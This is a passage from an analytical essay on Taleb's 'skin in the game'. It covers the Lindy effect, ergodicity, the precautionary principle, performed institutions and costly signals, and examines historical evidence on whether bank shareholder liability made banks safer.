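
as long as α is greater than 1. If α is 2, the expected remaining life equals the present age, as the actors said. If α is 3, it is half the present age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which is about how long signals from other civilisations might last, derives the converse: if expected remaining life is proportional to age, lifetimes must follow a power law of this kind.

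Most plays have less time left than these averages. With α at 2, half of the plays that reach day 200 will close within the next 83 days, and only a quarter will reach day 400. A few very long runs raise the average time left to 200 days.

The simplest explanation for the effect is selection. Weak plays close early, so a play that is still running is probably one of the stronger ones, even if no play gets stronger with age. But luck can produce the same pattern. In Borel's game, where talent plays no part, a pair that has been playing for any length of time has about a 71% chance of playing for as long again, because one player has probably built up a large lead.

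Some things do seem to follow the pattern. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) measured how long facts remain current in knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts about people, places and other entities. Over most of the observed range, older facts were less likely to be superseded, although in the best-fitting model the risk rises before it falls. But *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) found that the extinction risk of artiodactyls, the group of hoofed mammals that includes deer and pigs, does not depend on how long they have existed. People do not follow the pattern either, because they become more likely to die as they grow old.

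The effect is an assumption about how the risk of ending changes with age, and the forecast depends heavily on that assumption. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* uses the journal Nature, which was 123 years old in 1993, as an example. Under a rule proposed by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, the chance that something will last for at least another Y times its present age is 1/(1 + Y). The table compares that rule with two alternatives.

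| Nature's yearly risk of closing | Chance of another 123 years | Chance of another 492 years |
|---|---|---|
| Falls in proportion to age (Gott's rule) | 50% | 20% |
| Falls more slowly with age | 30% | 3% |
| Constant, at 1 in 60 | 13% | 0.03% |

Age alone cannot settle which row is right. That takes data on how similar journals have fared.

Taleb accepts that the Lindy effect "doesn't work for all domains", and noted that Lindy's itself went out of business on the day his book came out. He still applies it boldly in *Opacity*, his online notebook, where he surmises that any finding in psychology that works must have an antecedent in the classics, and that others will fail to replicate or to hold outside the experiment. For example, he credits the Roman historian Livy with the idea that losses hurt more than gains please. His general claim about psychology is testable, but he does not test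 it. A fair test would have to name the precedents before comparing replication rates, because ancient literature is large enough to supply a precedent for many findings after the fact.

Gwern is sceptical that tradition accumulates much wisdom. Large cultures rarely die out, and each contains thousands of practices, so a culture's survival is weak evidence for any one of them. He makes an exception for farming, where results come every year and matter to everyone. Traditional medicine lacks such clear feedback, so an old remedy may have lasted only because it killed too few people for anyone to notice. He argues that hardly any traditional medicine works beyond simple treatments like setting broken bones.

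### One path or many

So far, some members of the population have always survived. Something that faces a 1% chance of destruction every year has a 37% chance of lasting a century. If 100 independent firms each face that risk, about 37 will still exist after a century, and others can copy whatever they did right. If everyone depends on a single system with that risk, there is a 63% chance that nothing will be left.

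Taleb relates this to two kinds of average. *'Skin in the Game' by Nassim Nicholas Taleb* (2020), a review of his book, defines a time average as the average of one process over a long period. An ensemble average covers many processes at once. When the two agree in the long run, mathematicians call the process ergodic.

The average outcome and the median outcome can differ widely. Suppose a coin toss adds 50% to a player's wealth on heads and removes 40% on tails. The average across all players grows by 5% per toss, so after 100 tosses players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average. But a head and a tail together leave a player with 90% of what he had, so the median player ends up with 52 cents. Only about 14% of players finish ahead. The average is high because a very small number of players become enormously rich.

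The physicist Ole Peters uses comparisons like this to argue that economists have relied on the wrong average. In *The Peters Paradox*, the economist Roger Farmer replies that the contrast has nothing to do with ergodicity. In his view, the two pictures differ because Peters plots the logarithm of an average in one and a typical sequence of outcomes in the other. Economists can also explain why a person would refuse the bet by assuming that each extra dollar matters less to him the richer he is. Taleb told the Google audience to take all the risks they wanted as long as they made sure of being there tomorrow. That advice holds whoever is right about ergodicity, because a bankrupt player cannot benefit from other players' winnings.

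### The precautionary principle

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) turned this concern with survival into a rule for public policy. Under this rule, if an action has a suspected risk of severe harm to the public domain, nobody should take it without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and those who propose it bear the burden of proof. They would apply the rule only where harm could spread through a whole system and be irreversible. They leave everything else to ordinary risk management, which weighs costs against benefits.

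They argue that someone who takes a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin, survives, and keeps finding it reasonable to take the risk again will eventually be ruined, so people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable. They also measure harm by how long it lasts as well as how bad it is. Because ruin lasts forever, they count it as an infinite harm, and even a tiny probability of infinite harm outweighs any finite benefit.

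The first step depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If a danger starts at 1% a year and halves every year, the chance of surviving it for ever is about 98%. The risk can also grow. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation that ends the first time anybody uses a sufficiently destructive technology. If half of such civilisations would last 600 years with a constant number of entities able to use the technology, half would last only about 190 years if that number grew by 1% a year.

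Taleb and his co-authors use their rule to distinguish nuclear power from genetically modified crops. They think it is acceptable to weigh the costs and benefits of small amounts of nuclear power, because researchers have studied the dangers closely and an accident would do mainly local damage. They want severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can breed with wild plants and already made up almost 90% of American corn in 2014. They argue that in traditional breeding, a harmful variety dies out locally before it can spread.

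Taleb and colleagues have a good answer to the common objection that nothing is totally safe, so the principle would forbid crossing the road. A pedestrian's death does not cause everybody else to die, and may even teach others to be careful.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised the harder problem that every option carries risks, including doing nothing. If banning a crop added even a one-in-a-trillion chance of a famine that ended civilisation, the ban would carry an infinite expected harm as well. Taleb and colleagues dismiss appeals to famine as "no different from urging people to play Russian roulette" to escape poverty. That reply is reasonable if the only harm from a ban is ordinary hunger, but it does not help anyone choose between two options that could both end in ruin. Making that choice again requires comparing probabilities.

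They avoid some of these comparisons by treating natural risks as practically zero, since the earth has survived trillions of variations over three billion years. But as they say, we would not be here if it hadn't. Anyone who looks back over a planet's history must live on one that survived, however poor its chances were, so this record has the same survivorship bias as the records of surviving hedge funds.

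Critics also dispute whether genetically modified crops could cause ruin. Taleb and colleagues answer that a gambler who wants to understand roulette should ask a probabilist, not a carpenter. That is true of roulette because its possible outcomes are known. But whether ruin is a possible outcome of growing these crops is a question about plants and ecosystems, which probability theory cannot answer.

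These objections weaken the case for banning particular technologies, but selection still cannot remedy ruin. If an error destroys the whole system, no better-run parts are left to take over and nobody is left to copy them. The person who made the error has skin in the game because he dies with everyone else. Fear of dying may have made him careful, but his removal protects no one. Taleb and Sandis therefore make their rule stricter for systemic risks, saying that a certain class of people should never make some decisions. Taleb and colleagues would rather build barriers that stop failures from spreading, so that people can keep experimenting and learn from local mistakes. Where barriers are impossible, they want a rigorous analysis of the possible global harm before anyone acts.

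## How does the test separate genuine institutions from performed ones?

Elimination improves a population only if members drop out because they did the job badly. In many institutions, something else decides who stays, such as the good opinion of colleagues. Taleb uses this difference to separate genuine institutions from performed ones. Customers judge a plumber by whether the tap works, but academics judge each other. Taleb told the Google audience that any business will eventually rot if peers do the judging, "and not some contact with reality".

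### Peers and results

Taleb's first example came from a friend who had invested in a restaurant and noticed that the trade awards many prizes, in categories as narrow as the best sushi in lower Manhattan. Journalists and other restaurant owners choose the winners, and Taleb says most of the winners went out of business. He gave no figures, and restaurants close so often that the claim means little without a comparison with restaurants that won nothing.

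Daniel Sands's *Double-edged Stars* (2024) made a comparison of this kind in New York and found that restaurants with a Michelin star were more likely to close than similar ones without. But Michelin's anonymous inspectors are not the chefs' peers, and Sands does not suggest that the winners began cooking for one another. In his account, a star raised diners' expectations and led landlords, suppliers and staff to ask for more money.

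In his 2018 book, Taleb uses restaurants as his example of a healthy trade because their owners worry about customers, not other owners. He contrasts them with journalists, who worry more about other journalists than about readers, and with architects who build to impress other architects. The same restaurant can therefore pass or fail his test, depending on whether its owner is focused on customers or on winning a prize.

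Taleb drew the distinction from his own career. In a draft chapter, *An Expert Named Lindy* (2020), he recalls a head of department who warned him that academics would now judge him and that "life is about peer assessment". An old trader had told him the opposite, that if the other traders liked him, he was doing something wrong. Taleb accepts peers as valuable collaborators but not as the final judges. He thinks university administrators are worse judges, because they know the work only through outward signs. Kling, in *Playing the Game of Life to Avoid Losing*, quotes Taleb's resulting definition of a free person as someone whose fate does not depend centrally or directly on peer assessment.

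Customers are not the final judge either. Taleb writes in the draft that he could fool even his accountant with steady earnings that hid a large risk, and that only future readers count. He is less strict about this in practice. On *Nassim Nicholas Taleb's Home Page*, he asks people who book him for lectures not to offer honorary degrees or awards, but he also notes with satisfaction that his book went to no reviewer and still opened at number two on the New York Times bestseller list, although first-week sales prove very little by his own standard.

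### The green lumber trader

Judging people by results also changes what counts as knowledge. Farnam Street quotes a passage from *Antifragile* in which Taleb retells a story from a trader's memoir, *What I Learned Losing a Million Dollars*. Joe Siegel, one of the most successful traders in "green lumber", believed it was lumber painted green, when it is actually freshly cut, undried wood. The memoir's narrator had grand theories about why prices move, and he went bust.

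Siegel needed to predict the flow of buy and sell orders, and he could do that without knowing why the wood was called green. An examiner who asked him to define his product would have failed him. Taleb calls this error the green lumber fallacy, in which an outsider mistakes the knowledge he can see for the knowledge the work requires. When Taleb hired traders, he was wary of cultured candidates who were interesting to talk to, because they could easily come to believe they were good at trading too.

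The contrast between the two men is less neat than Taleb makes it. Jim Paul, the narrator, lost his million in soybean oil, not in green lumber as Taleb told the Google audience, and he blamed his own psychology more than his theories. Siegel is a single survivor, so he may just have been lucky. Farnam Street adds that he might not have been much good outside the trading room. His ignorance was harmless only as long as the wood's moisture didn't affect prices.

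### The surgeon who looks like a butcher

Taleb asked the Google audience to choose between two surgeons with the same track record and rank at the same hospital. One looks like a surgeon in a Hollywood film and the other like a butcher. Taleb would pick the butcher, because he must have overcome a lot of prejudice to get so far.

A simple model shows when this is right. Suppose surgeons' skill and looks are unrelated, each ranges evenly from 0 to 10, and the hospital promotes anyone whose two scores add up to at least 12. A surgeon with looks of 9 needs a skill of only 3, so the average skill among promoted surgeons with those looks is 6.5. A surgeon with looks of 3 needs a skill of at least 9, so the average is 9.5. Among promoted surgeons, skill and looks have a correlation of −0.5, even though they are unrelated among surgeons as a whole. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

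The butcher's advantage depends on how the hospital promotes people and on how much the patient already knows:

| What the patient knows | Average skill, looks of 9 | Average skill, looks of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion required a total of 12 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| The same, and the record shows a skill of at least 6 | 8 | 9.5 |
| The same, and the record shows a skill of at least 9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Promotion required a skill of 6 and ignored looks | 8 | 8 |

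The inference therefore works only if looks counted towards promotion and the track record leaves some doubt about skill, as real records do. Suppose one surgeon loses 2% of his patients and another loses 4%. If each performs 100 operations, the second will have no more deaths than the first about a quarter of the time.

The other condition is awkward for Taleb, because his argument works best in a field that is partly performed, where people must look right as well as do the job. He told his audience that the butcher had been judged "entirely by the track record", which he sees as the mark of a field with skin in the game. But if the hospital had looked only at results, the butcher would have had no prejudice to overcome, and a patient could learn nothing from his looks.

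Taleb also advises employers to hire the candidate with the least prestigious education, "conditional on an equal set of skills". Big Think similarly extends "Taleb's Surgeon" to choices between equally competent candidates. This advice makes sense only if the candidates look equal on imperfect evidence, because if their skills really are equal, there is nothing left to infer about them. It would also stop working if widely followed, since a surgeon can easily dress like a butcher once patients prefer surgeons who look like butchers.

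### Organisations that survive on appearances

Sociologists described performed institutions decades before Taleb did. Researchers kept finding that organisations' formal plans had little to do with their daily work, so Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why modern organisations have so many departments, programmes and procedures. They answered that organisations adopt these structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy, which brings it money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures work. For example, a company may commission econometric forecasts that nobody reads or believes. The forecasts reassure investors, and if a plan fails, managers can show that they followed a prudent procedure.

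The structure an organisation is expected to have often interferes with its work, so the organisation keeps the two separate. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling. Managers leave the work to professionals and avoid looking at it closely. Goals become vague, and organisations measure activity instead of results. Hospitals "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information about cure rates. Inspections continue as a ceremony. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees cooperate by accepting credentials at face value.

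Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. People who assume their colleagues are acting in good faith often work hard behind the scenes to make things work. They take no position on whether such organisations serve society well. They also think every organisation is a mixture. Customers can inspect a car and governments can ban it, but nobody can discredit a high school graduate so easily. A car maker therefore depends more on its results than a school does, though even a car maker has departments whose contribution is obscure.

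Their paper is theoretical, but later researchers found decoupling in practice. James Westphal and Edward Zajac studied 570 large American corporations in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-term Incentive Plans* (1994). Many adopted plans that were supposed to tie the chief executive's pay to long-term results, then made little or no use of them, so a company can perform even its commitment to incentives.

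Taleb expects an institution without contact with reality to rot, but Meyer and Rowan expect it to last, because governments go on funding schools and hospitals almost automatically. They predict that organisations which base their claim to support on evaluations will be less likely to survive. In *An Expert Named Lindy*, Taleb allows that things without skin in the game may survive "for a while" before they collapse, but he does not say how long. An institution's age therefore cannot show whether it is genuine or performed, since a school may have lasted because it teaches well or because nobody has measured what its pupils learn.

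Audits can become ceremonies too. Power's *The Audit Society* describes how auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as it spread from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. He argued that auditors often could not judge the work itself, so they checked whether the organisation had a system for checking it. An organisation could then pass by producing the right records. Power's later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), is more favourable, concluding that auditing does not inherently subvert an organisation's values and may add to them.

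In *Looking Like a State* (2013), Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews describe a similar pattern in poor countries' governments. They call it isomorphic mimicry, a term that recalls harmless snakes with the colouring of venomous ones. A government copies the laws and organisation chart of an agency that works well elsewhere, and foreign donors reward it for the reform before anyone can tell whether the new agency does anything. An agency's official rules can differ widely from what happens in practice. When Marianne Bertrand and colleagues (2007) studied driving licences in Delhi, the city had a licensing office and a compulsory driving test, but people could pay private agents to get them licences without the test.

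The donors and investors in these cases matter because they can see an institution's form long before they see its results, if they ever do. They are not peers of the organisations they support, but peers are often in the same position, as are voters, accreditors and customers.

### Signals that are expensive to fake

People who cannot see results can look for sacrifices that an insincere person would not make. Taleb gets angry at hotel signs that ask guests to save the planet by reusing their towels. The hotel saves money on laundry, so it would put up the sign whether or not anyone there cared about the planet. He contrasts virtue that requires no sacrifice with Socrates, who stood up for his ideas, and with journalists who worked under Latin American dictatorships.

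Taleb often treats unpopularity as a sign of risk. He writes that unpopular acts "signal some risk taking and genuine behavior", though he denies that virtue is unpopular by nature. He therefore treats swearing on Twitter as a risky act that signals freedom and competence. The Economist's reviewer suggests that people who swear there may be bullying others to hide how weak their arguments are. If so, swearing is no riskier for incompetent people than for competent ones, so it signals nothing.

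The economist Michael Spence had shown in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that a signal can separate people who have a quality from people who lack it only if it costs the first group less. Suppose some workers produce 2 and others produce 1, and an employer cannot tell them apart. Education teaches them nothing useful, but a year of it costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive one 1, perhaps because he finds it harder. The employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 years of education and 1 to everyone else, so that much education raises a worker's pay by 1. A productive worker gets it because it costs him only 0.75, while an unproductive worker doesn't because it would cost him 1.5. If it cost both of them 0.75, both would get it and the employer still couldn't tell them apart.

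A signal therefore has to be harder to send for people who lack the quality than for people who have it, and difficulty alone is not enough. Foster and Young's deposit for fund managers fails because it costs the fraudulent Oz no more on average than it costs a skilled manager. The biologist Amotz Zahavi, from whom Taleb took the example of the peacock's tail, made a related argument about animals in *Mate Selection* (1975).

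An honest person may not have to sacrifice anything to show sincerity. In *The Evolution of Costly Displays, Cooperation and Religion*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2009) argues that people have evolved to trust a teacher more when he gives "credibility-enhancing displays", which are actions that would go against his own interests if he didn't believe what he said. For example, someone who says that a wild mushroom is safe can eat one, which is no sacrifice for him if he believes it. Similarly, a company's promise to hold back a dangerous AI system is more credible if only a sincere company would accept the losses from keeping it.

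But the display shows only that the speaker believes the mushroom is safe, and he may still be poisoned. Martyrs, likewise, are persuasive whether or not their religion is true. In Henrich's model, learning from such displays can let a belief and a burdensome practice sustain each other, even when the burden is heavy.

In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler tested whether demanding rules help groups last. They counted the requirements that 83 nineteenth-century American communes placed on their members, such as giving up alcohol, meat or private possessions. The 30 religious communes imposed more than twice as many on average as the 53 secular ones. Religious communes that demanded more survived longer, but the number of demands made no clear difference among the secular ones. An earlier study by Sosis of 200 communes found that 39% of the religious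 ones and 6% of the secular ones were still going after 20 years.

The result for secular communes counts against the simplest theory, that any costly rule keeps out uncommitted people. Sosis and Bressler also could not assign rules to communes at random, so strict rules may have partly resulted from existing commitment. A commune's survival shows that its members cooperated, but it doesn't show that their beliefs about God or farming were correct.

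### Five questions

These arguments suggest five questions to ask about an institution:

- Who decides?
- What would count as failure?
- What does the decider then lose?
- Can the decider leave with the gains first?
- Does failure lead to removal or correction?

We can't tell what a decision-maker stands to lose without knowing who decides, and that can be hard to find out. Meyer and Rowan note that if someone asks who chooses what a school teaches, many parties, from governments to individual teachers, may say that they do.

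The definition of failure matters just as much, because a badly chosen measure can penalise the better decision. Taleb gives the example of a cancer for which laser surgery may have worse five-year results than radiation. Radiation tends to cause second tumours later, so fewer of its patients survive the disease for 20 years. Doctors judged on five-year results have an incentive to choose radiation, and penalising them for every death within five years would strengthen that incentive.

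The decider's loss has to follow from the harm the decision causes. Skeptic's reviewer asks whether a high school football coach who puts his players' brains at risk should suffer concussions himself, or whether losing the game is enough. Losing the game is a real loss, but it gives the coach no reason to protect his players, and may give him a reason to leave an injured one on the field.

A decision-maker may escape a loss that arrives late. Taleb complains that many company founders lack true skin in the game because they aim to sell the company or list it on the stock market. He says they can be recognised by their ability to write a convincing business plan. Such a founder needs the company to look sound until the sale, whereas someone who plans to keep the company depends on it being sound for much longer.

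The table applies the questions to three cases:

| | Restaurant owner | Oz, the fictional fund manager | IndyMac's supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The owner | Oz | Examiners and their superiors |
| What would count as failure? | Customers stop coming | The fund crashes | The bank collapses after years of good ratings |
| What does the decider then lose? | Savings and livelihood | Future fees | Reputation, and possibly a job |
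| Can the decider leave with the gains first? | Only by selling in time | Yes, with a 59% chance of five years without a crash | Yes, by changing jobs |
| Does failure lead to removal or correction? | Removal, often quickly | No, he can open another fund | Congress voted in 2010 to abolish the agency |

The supervisor's case shows why the last question needs a careful answer. Abolition is the most severe penalty an agency can face, but it came two years after IndyMac's collapse, and most of the staff, including most of those who had made the agency's decisions, moved to the regulators that took over its work. Whether supervision improved depends on what those people and their new employers learned.

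### Mathematicians, customers and judges

Mathematics is a counterexample to Taleb's dividing line. Usually only other mathematicians judge a mathematician's work, yet the field has stayed sound. Taleb partly accepts this, writing in *An Expert Named Lindy* that hard science "might be robust" to the problem. Mathematics is probably robust because mathematicians can check a proof step by step, so a student with no reputation can refute a professor.

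Peers still make mistakes. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years until Percy Heawood found the error. The error did Kempe little harm. He later became treasurer of the Royal Society and received a knighthood. Mathematicians corrected the result without punishing him, which suggests that a reliable check can serve some of the purpose that Taleb assigns to personal loss.

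Taleb's draft cites a project that repeated 100 published psychology studies and confirmed only 39 of them. He takes this as evidence against peer judgement, and it does show that reviewers had let many weak results through. But the people who ran the replications were psychologists too, and by repeating the experiments they found problems that reviewers had missed when they only read the papers. Taleb would have researchers earn their living outside research, for instance as firefighters or postmen. That would make them less dependent on colleagues' opinions, but it would not make anybody repeat their experiments.

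Customers have the opposite weakness, because they are independent of the trade but often cannot see the harm. Diners can tell whether a meal is good, but not whether eating it every week will damage their hearts. Householders cannot see that a pipe is putting lead into their water. An inspector who knows plumbing is more likely to notice, and he may well be a former plumber. Customers may also keep buying after quality has visibly fallen. Taleb told the Google audience that tourists kept coming to Lindy's, his favourite restaurant, for a while after its cheesecake became inedible.

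Taleb's rule faces a harder problem with judges and regulators, whom people trust because they have no stake in the outcome. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the United States Supreme Court considered a village mayor who also sat as a judge and received a fee only when he convicted the defendant. The court ruled that his personal stake in the verdict denied the defendant a fair trial.

One reply is that a judge should have a stake in judging well but not in who wins. Taleb comes close to this when he writes that a conflict of interest is no problem if it is "congruous with downside risk". The mayor could gain from a wrongful conviction and lost nothing by it, so he would fail Taleb's test as well. But it is hard to find a penalty that follows only from bad judgement, and elections don't provide one. Gregory Huber and Sanford Gordon, in *Accountability and Coercion* (2004), found that trial judges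 in Pennsylvania gave longer sentences as their next election approached. Those judges risked losing their jobs for seeming lenient rather than for making errors. A drug regulator is in a similar position if the public blames her for approving a dangerous drug but never hears about patients who died waiting for a good one.

Courts mostly rely on correcting judges' mistakes rather than punishing judges for them. Judges publish their reasons, and a higher court can overturn a decision while the judge keeps her salary and her post. A judge appointed for life also fits Taleb's description of a free person very well, since her fate hardly depends on what her peers think of her. But life tenure also protects her from most of the consequences of being wrong, so the quality of her work depends on whether someone else can find and reverse her mistakes.

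## Does making decision-makers pay for losses make banks safer?

Banks offer a better test of Taleb's argument than houses or helicopters, because American law once made some bankers lose more than others when their banks failed. Shareholders today have limited liability, so they can lose only what they invested. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, shareholders in most American banks had double liability. Someone who had put $100 into a bank could lose that money and then owe up to another $100 to its depositors and other creditors. The United States abandoned double liability after the Great Depression, but economists have since used historical records to study whether bankers with more to lose ran safer banks.

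### Bank presidents and their wives' property

How much a New England banker could lose also depended on when he had married. Under the common law, a husband took ownership of his wife's movable property, and his creditors could claim it. Between 1844 and 1862, all six New England states passed laws that protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change.

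A column on the economics site VoxEU gives the example of a banker with $100 who marries a woman with $100 and invests $75 in his bank. If the bank fails, depositors can claim another $75 from the household if the couple married under the old law, but only the $25 he has left in his own name if they married under the new one.

In *For Richer, for Poorer*, Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2018) used this difference to study the region's national banks between 1867 and 1880. They traced 546 of the 687 men who were bank presidents before the panic of 1873. These presidents earned a flat salary with no bonus, and in a subset of about 100, the average president owned 20% of his bank's shares. The federal regulator enforced double liability strictly, although it collected only 41% of the $6.8 million it demanded from shareholders in the 1870s.

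Presidents who had married under the new laws were nearly ten years younger than the others, so a simple comparison could confuse the law's effect with that of age. The researchers compared presidents who lived in the same county, were of similar age and had first married at a similar age. The remaining differences in protection came from the timing of each state's law and from remarriage. A man whose first wife died after the law changed could, by remarrying, gain protection that his neighbour lacked, without either man having planned it. Among the protected presidents, 45% had remarried after a wife's death, compared with 11% of the others.

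The table gives the average for all the banks and the difference associated with a protected president.

| | Average bank | Difference within a county | Difference after also allowing for age and age at first marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans and securities per $100 of capital, before the panic | $134 | +$9 | +$8 |
| Loans above the legal limit for one borrower, as a share of all loans | 6% | +4 points | +3 points |
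| Mortgages, which the law forbade, as a share of all loans | 4% | +3 points | +2 points |
| Earnings in 1873–1878, as a share of capital | 26% | −4 points | −5 points |
| Change in deposits, 1873–1878 | +1% | −12 points | −13 points |

Capital here means the owners' money in the bank, so the first row shows that banks with protected presidents relied more on borrowing. Before the panic, these banks had no more overdue loans than other banks, but they wrote off fewer of them. Writing off a loan usually meant cutting the dividend, so a president who kept renewing the loan could keep paying dividends to himself and the other shareholders.

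Elijah Drew's bank in Boston is an extreme case. Drew married his second wife just after Massachusetts changed its law, and she inherited $250,000 in 1873. He ignored an examiner's advice to stop paying dividends, and some of his largest loans turned out to depend on land speculation in Houston. After the bank collapsed in 1877, the regulator recovered none of its $140,000 claim against Drew. Mrs Drew had promised to support the bank, but she broke her promise when she learned how much it had lost.

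The effects on borrowing and losses were largest where the wife came from a richer family than her husband. We would expect this if the protection itself was the cause, since the law did little for a man whose wife owned nothing. Koudijs and colleagues also found no cluster of weddings just after the laws passed, which suggests that future bankers did not time their marriages to gain protection.

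The evidence has weak points. Only about 120 of the presidents had protection, and several of the estimates are barely distinguishable from chance. When the researchers looked at banks that changed presidents, the effect on borrowing was about half as large. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021) still reached the same conclusions in the version published in the *Journal of Finance*, and also reported that protected presidents made more fraudulent loans.

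Safer banks could still harm the economy if they refused to finance good but risky projects. The researchers tested for this by checking whether about 900 manufacturing firms used steam engines, which were expensive to install, in 1870. Firms in counties with more bank capital were more likely to have one, but the share of that capital belonging to banks with protected presidents made no difference. The test therefore found no sign that lower liability encouraged investment, though it covered only one technology in one year. In the depression that followed, lending fell about 8% further at the banks with protected presidents.

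### Neighbouring states in the Great Depression

The New England study compares individuals, while *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compares whole states during the Great Depression, using about 4,200 state-regulated banks. Six of the states, including New Jersey and Missouri, gave bank shareholders limited liability. The researchers paired them with double-liability neighbours, such as New York and Kentucky, that belonged to the same Federal Reserve district and whose federally regulated banks had failed at similar rates. They kept only banks of similar size.

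A bank counted as distressed if it closed (even temporarily), was taken over by another bank, or had to raise new capital to replace losses. Between 1929 and February 1933, about 37% of the limited-liability banks became distressed, compared with just under 29% of the double-liability banks. The gap was 8.4 percentage points, which made distress 29% more common under limited liability. The limited-liability banks had the higher distress rate in all eight pairs.

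Most of the gap came from takeovers. In this period takeovers were usually a sign of trouble, since the banks involved wrote down their capital in 84% of cases. Permanent closures were 20% more common under limited liability.

If a government makes banks hold more capital, they may fail less often because they can absorb larger losses, even if nobody behaves differently. Under double liability, however, shareholders paid only after a bank had failed, so their money could not have kept it open. The lower failure rate therefore suggests that the threat of paying changed how people ran the banks.

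Aldunate and colleagues did not observe that change directly. In 1928, the two groups of banks held similar amounts of cash and capital. From the limited-liability banks' higher failure rate in later years, the researchers infer that these banks made riskier loans or took bigger gambles after their first losses. Reports on the closed banks support this inference. They attributed the additional closures mainly to overdue loans, with depositor runs contributing only about 30% as much.

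The main worry is that the states may have differed in some other way. When the researchers adjusted for differences in other banking rules, the gap fell from 8.4 to 6.3 points. When they used federally regulated banks, which had double liability everywhere, to adjust for local conditions, the gap grew to about 10 points but became less certain, since a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if liability had no effect. Earlier studies also disagreed with one another. In one, Richard Grossman found that states with limited liability had more bank failures in normal times but fewer in crises.

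### What depositors stopped doing

Depositors, as well as shareholders, could restrain a bank. There was no federal deposit insurance before 1934, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money from a reckless bank. *Reducing Moral Hazard at the Expense of Market Discipline* (Anderson, Barth and Choi, 2018), a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation working paper, argues that double liability weakened this reason by promising depositors some compensation.

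An invented example based on their model shows how large this effect could be. A deposit earns 10% interest. A cautious bank has a 98% chance of repaying it and a reckless bank has an 85% chance. A dollar left in a cautious bank is worth about $1.08 on average, and a dollar left in a reckless one about 94 cents, while a dollar withdrawn is worth $1. A depositor who hears a rumour that the bank is reckless should withdraw if he thinks it is more than 55% likely to be true. If the shareholders of a failed bank owe him 25 cents for each dollar he deposited, he can wait until he is 75% sure. A banker who knows this has less to fear from being reckless, although he also has more to lose if the bank fails. The model cannot determine which effect is larger.

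Anderson and colleagues studied 302 federally and state-chartered banks in New York and New Jersey. All had double liability except New Jersey's state-chartered banks, which had limited liability. If double liability made banks safer, state-chartered banks should have compared worse with federally chartered ones in New Jersey than in New York. The researchers detected no such difference in cash or capital between 1925 and 1929. They stress that their estimates are imprecise, so the result doesn't rule out an effect.

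During the Depression, limited-liability banks paid higher interest than the other banks, but their deposit losses were still about 2.75 percentage points greater every six months.

These results contradict Aldunate and colleagues less than they seem to. Both groups compared the two kinds of bank on cash and capital before the Depression and found no clear difference. They disagree about risks that the balance sheets did not show. Aldunate and colleagues think depositors left the limited-liability banks because those banks were in worse condition. Anderson and colleagues adjusted for each bank's cash and capital before comparing withdrawals, but that adjustment would miss any danger in the loans. Depositors probably did watch double-liability banks less closely, but in the larger sample those banks still failed less often, so any loss of vigilance did not cancel out the benefit.

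Anderson and colleagues suggest that depositors may also explain why the New England study found an effect on visible risk and theirs did not. Depositors could tell a national bank from a state bank by its name, and could demand more interest or withdraw their money in response. It was much harder to find out when a bank's president had married. Some depositors may still have known, since banks with protected presidents lost about 7% more of their deposits in the panic of 1873.

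### Chief executives with large shareholdings

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) examined 98 large American financial firms and found some evidence that those whose chief executives owned more shares did worse in the financial crisis of 2007–2008. We would expect the opposite if losses made bankers careful.

The median chief executive in 2006 held stock and options worth more than eight times that year's pay, so a fall in the share price could easily wipe out more than a year's pay. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured how many dollars each chief executive would gain or lose if the share price moved. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure was associated with stock returns 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007 and 2008, and a return on shareholders' equity 10.5 points lower in 2008.

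The chief executives did not sell their shares before the crash, and many lost fortunes. Fahlenbrach and Stulz conclude that they took risks they believed shareholders would welcome and did not foresee the result. But the shareholdings were not assigned at random. A banker who was very confident in his strategy might both keep more of his shares and lend more boldly, in which case the shares did not cause the bolder lending.

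In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) object to judging executives by their final losses. Commentators had often cited Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, as proof that pay could not have encouraged recklessness, because each firm's chairman had held shares worth more than $900 million at their peak that lost nearly all their value. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann added up what the top five executives at each firm had taken out over the previous eight years.

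| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of their holdings at the start | about $800 million | about $600 million |
| Cash bonuses | over $300 million | over $150 million |
| Sales of shares and options | about $1.1 billion | about $850 million |
| Total taken out | about $1.4 billion | about $1 billion |

The executives at Bear Stearns took out about $600 million more than their initial holdings had been worth, and those at Lehman took out about $400 million more. Investors who held their shares from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money, but neither firm took back any bonuses.

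Both accounts can be true because Fahlenbrach and Stulz started from what chief executives held at the end of 2006 and found that they did not rush to sell, while Bebchuk and colleagues counted the sales that executives had been making regularly for years. Taleb and Sandis require that fund managers be able to end up worse off even after counting everything they have earned. By that standard, the executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman did not have enough at stake.

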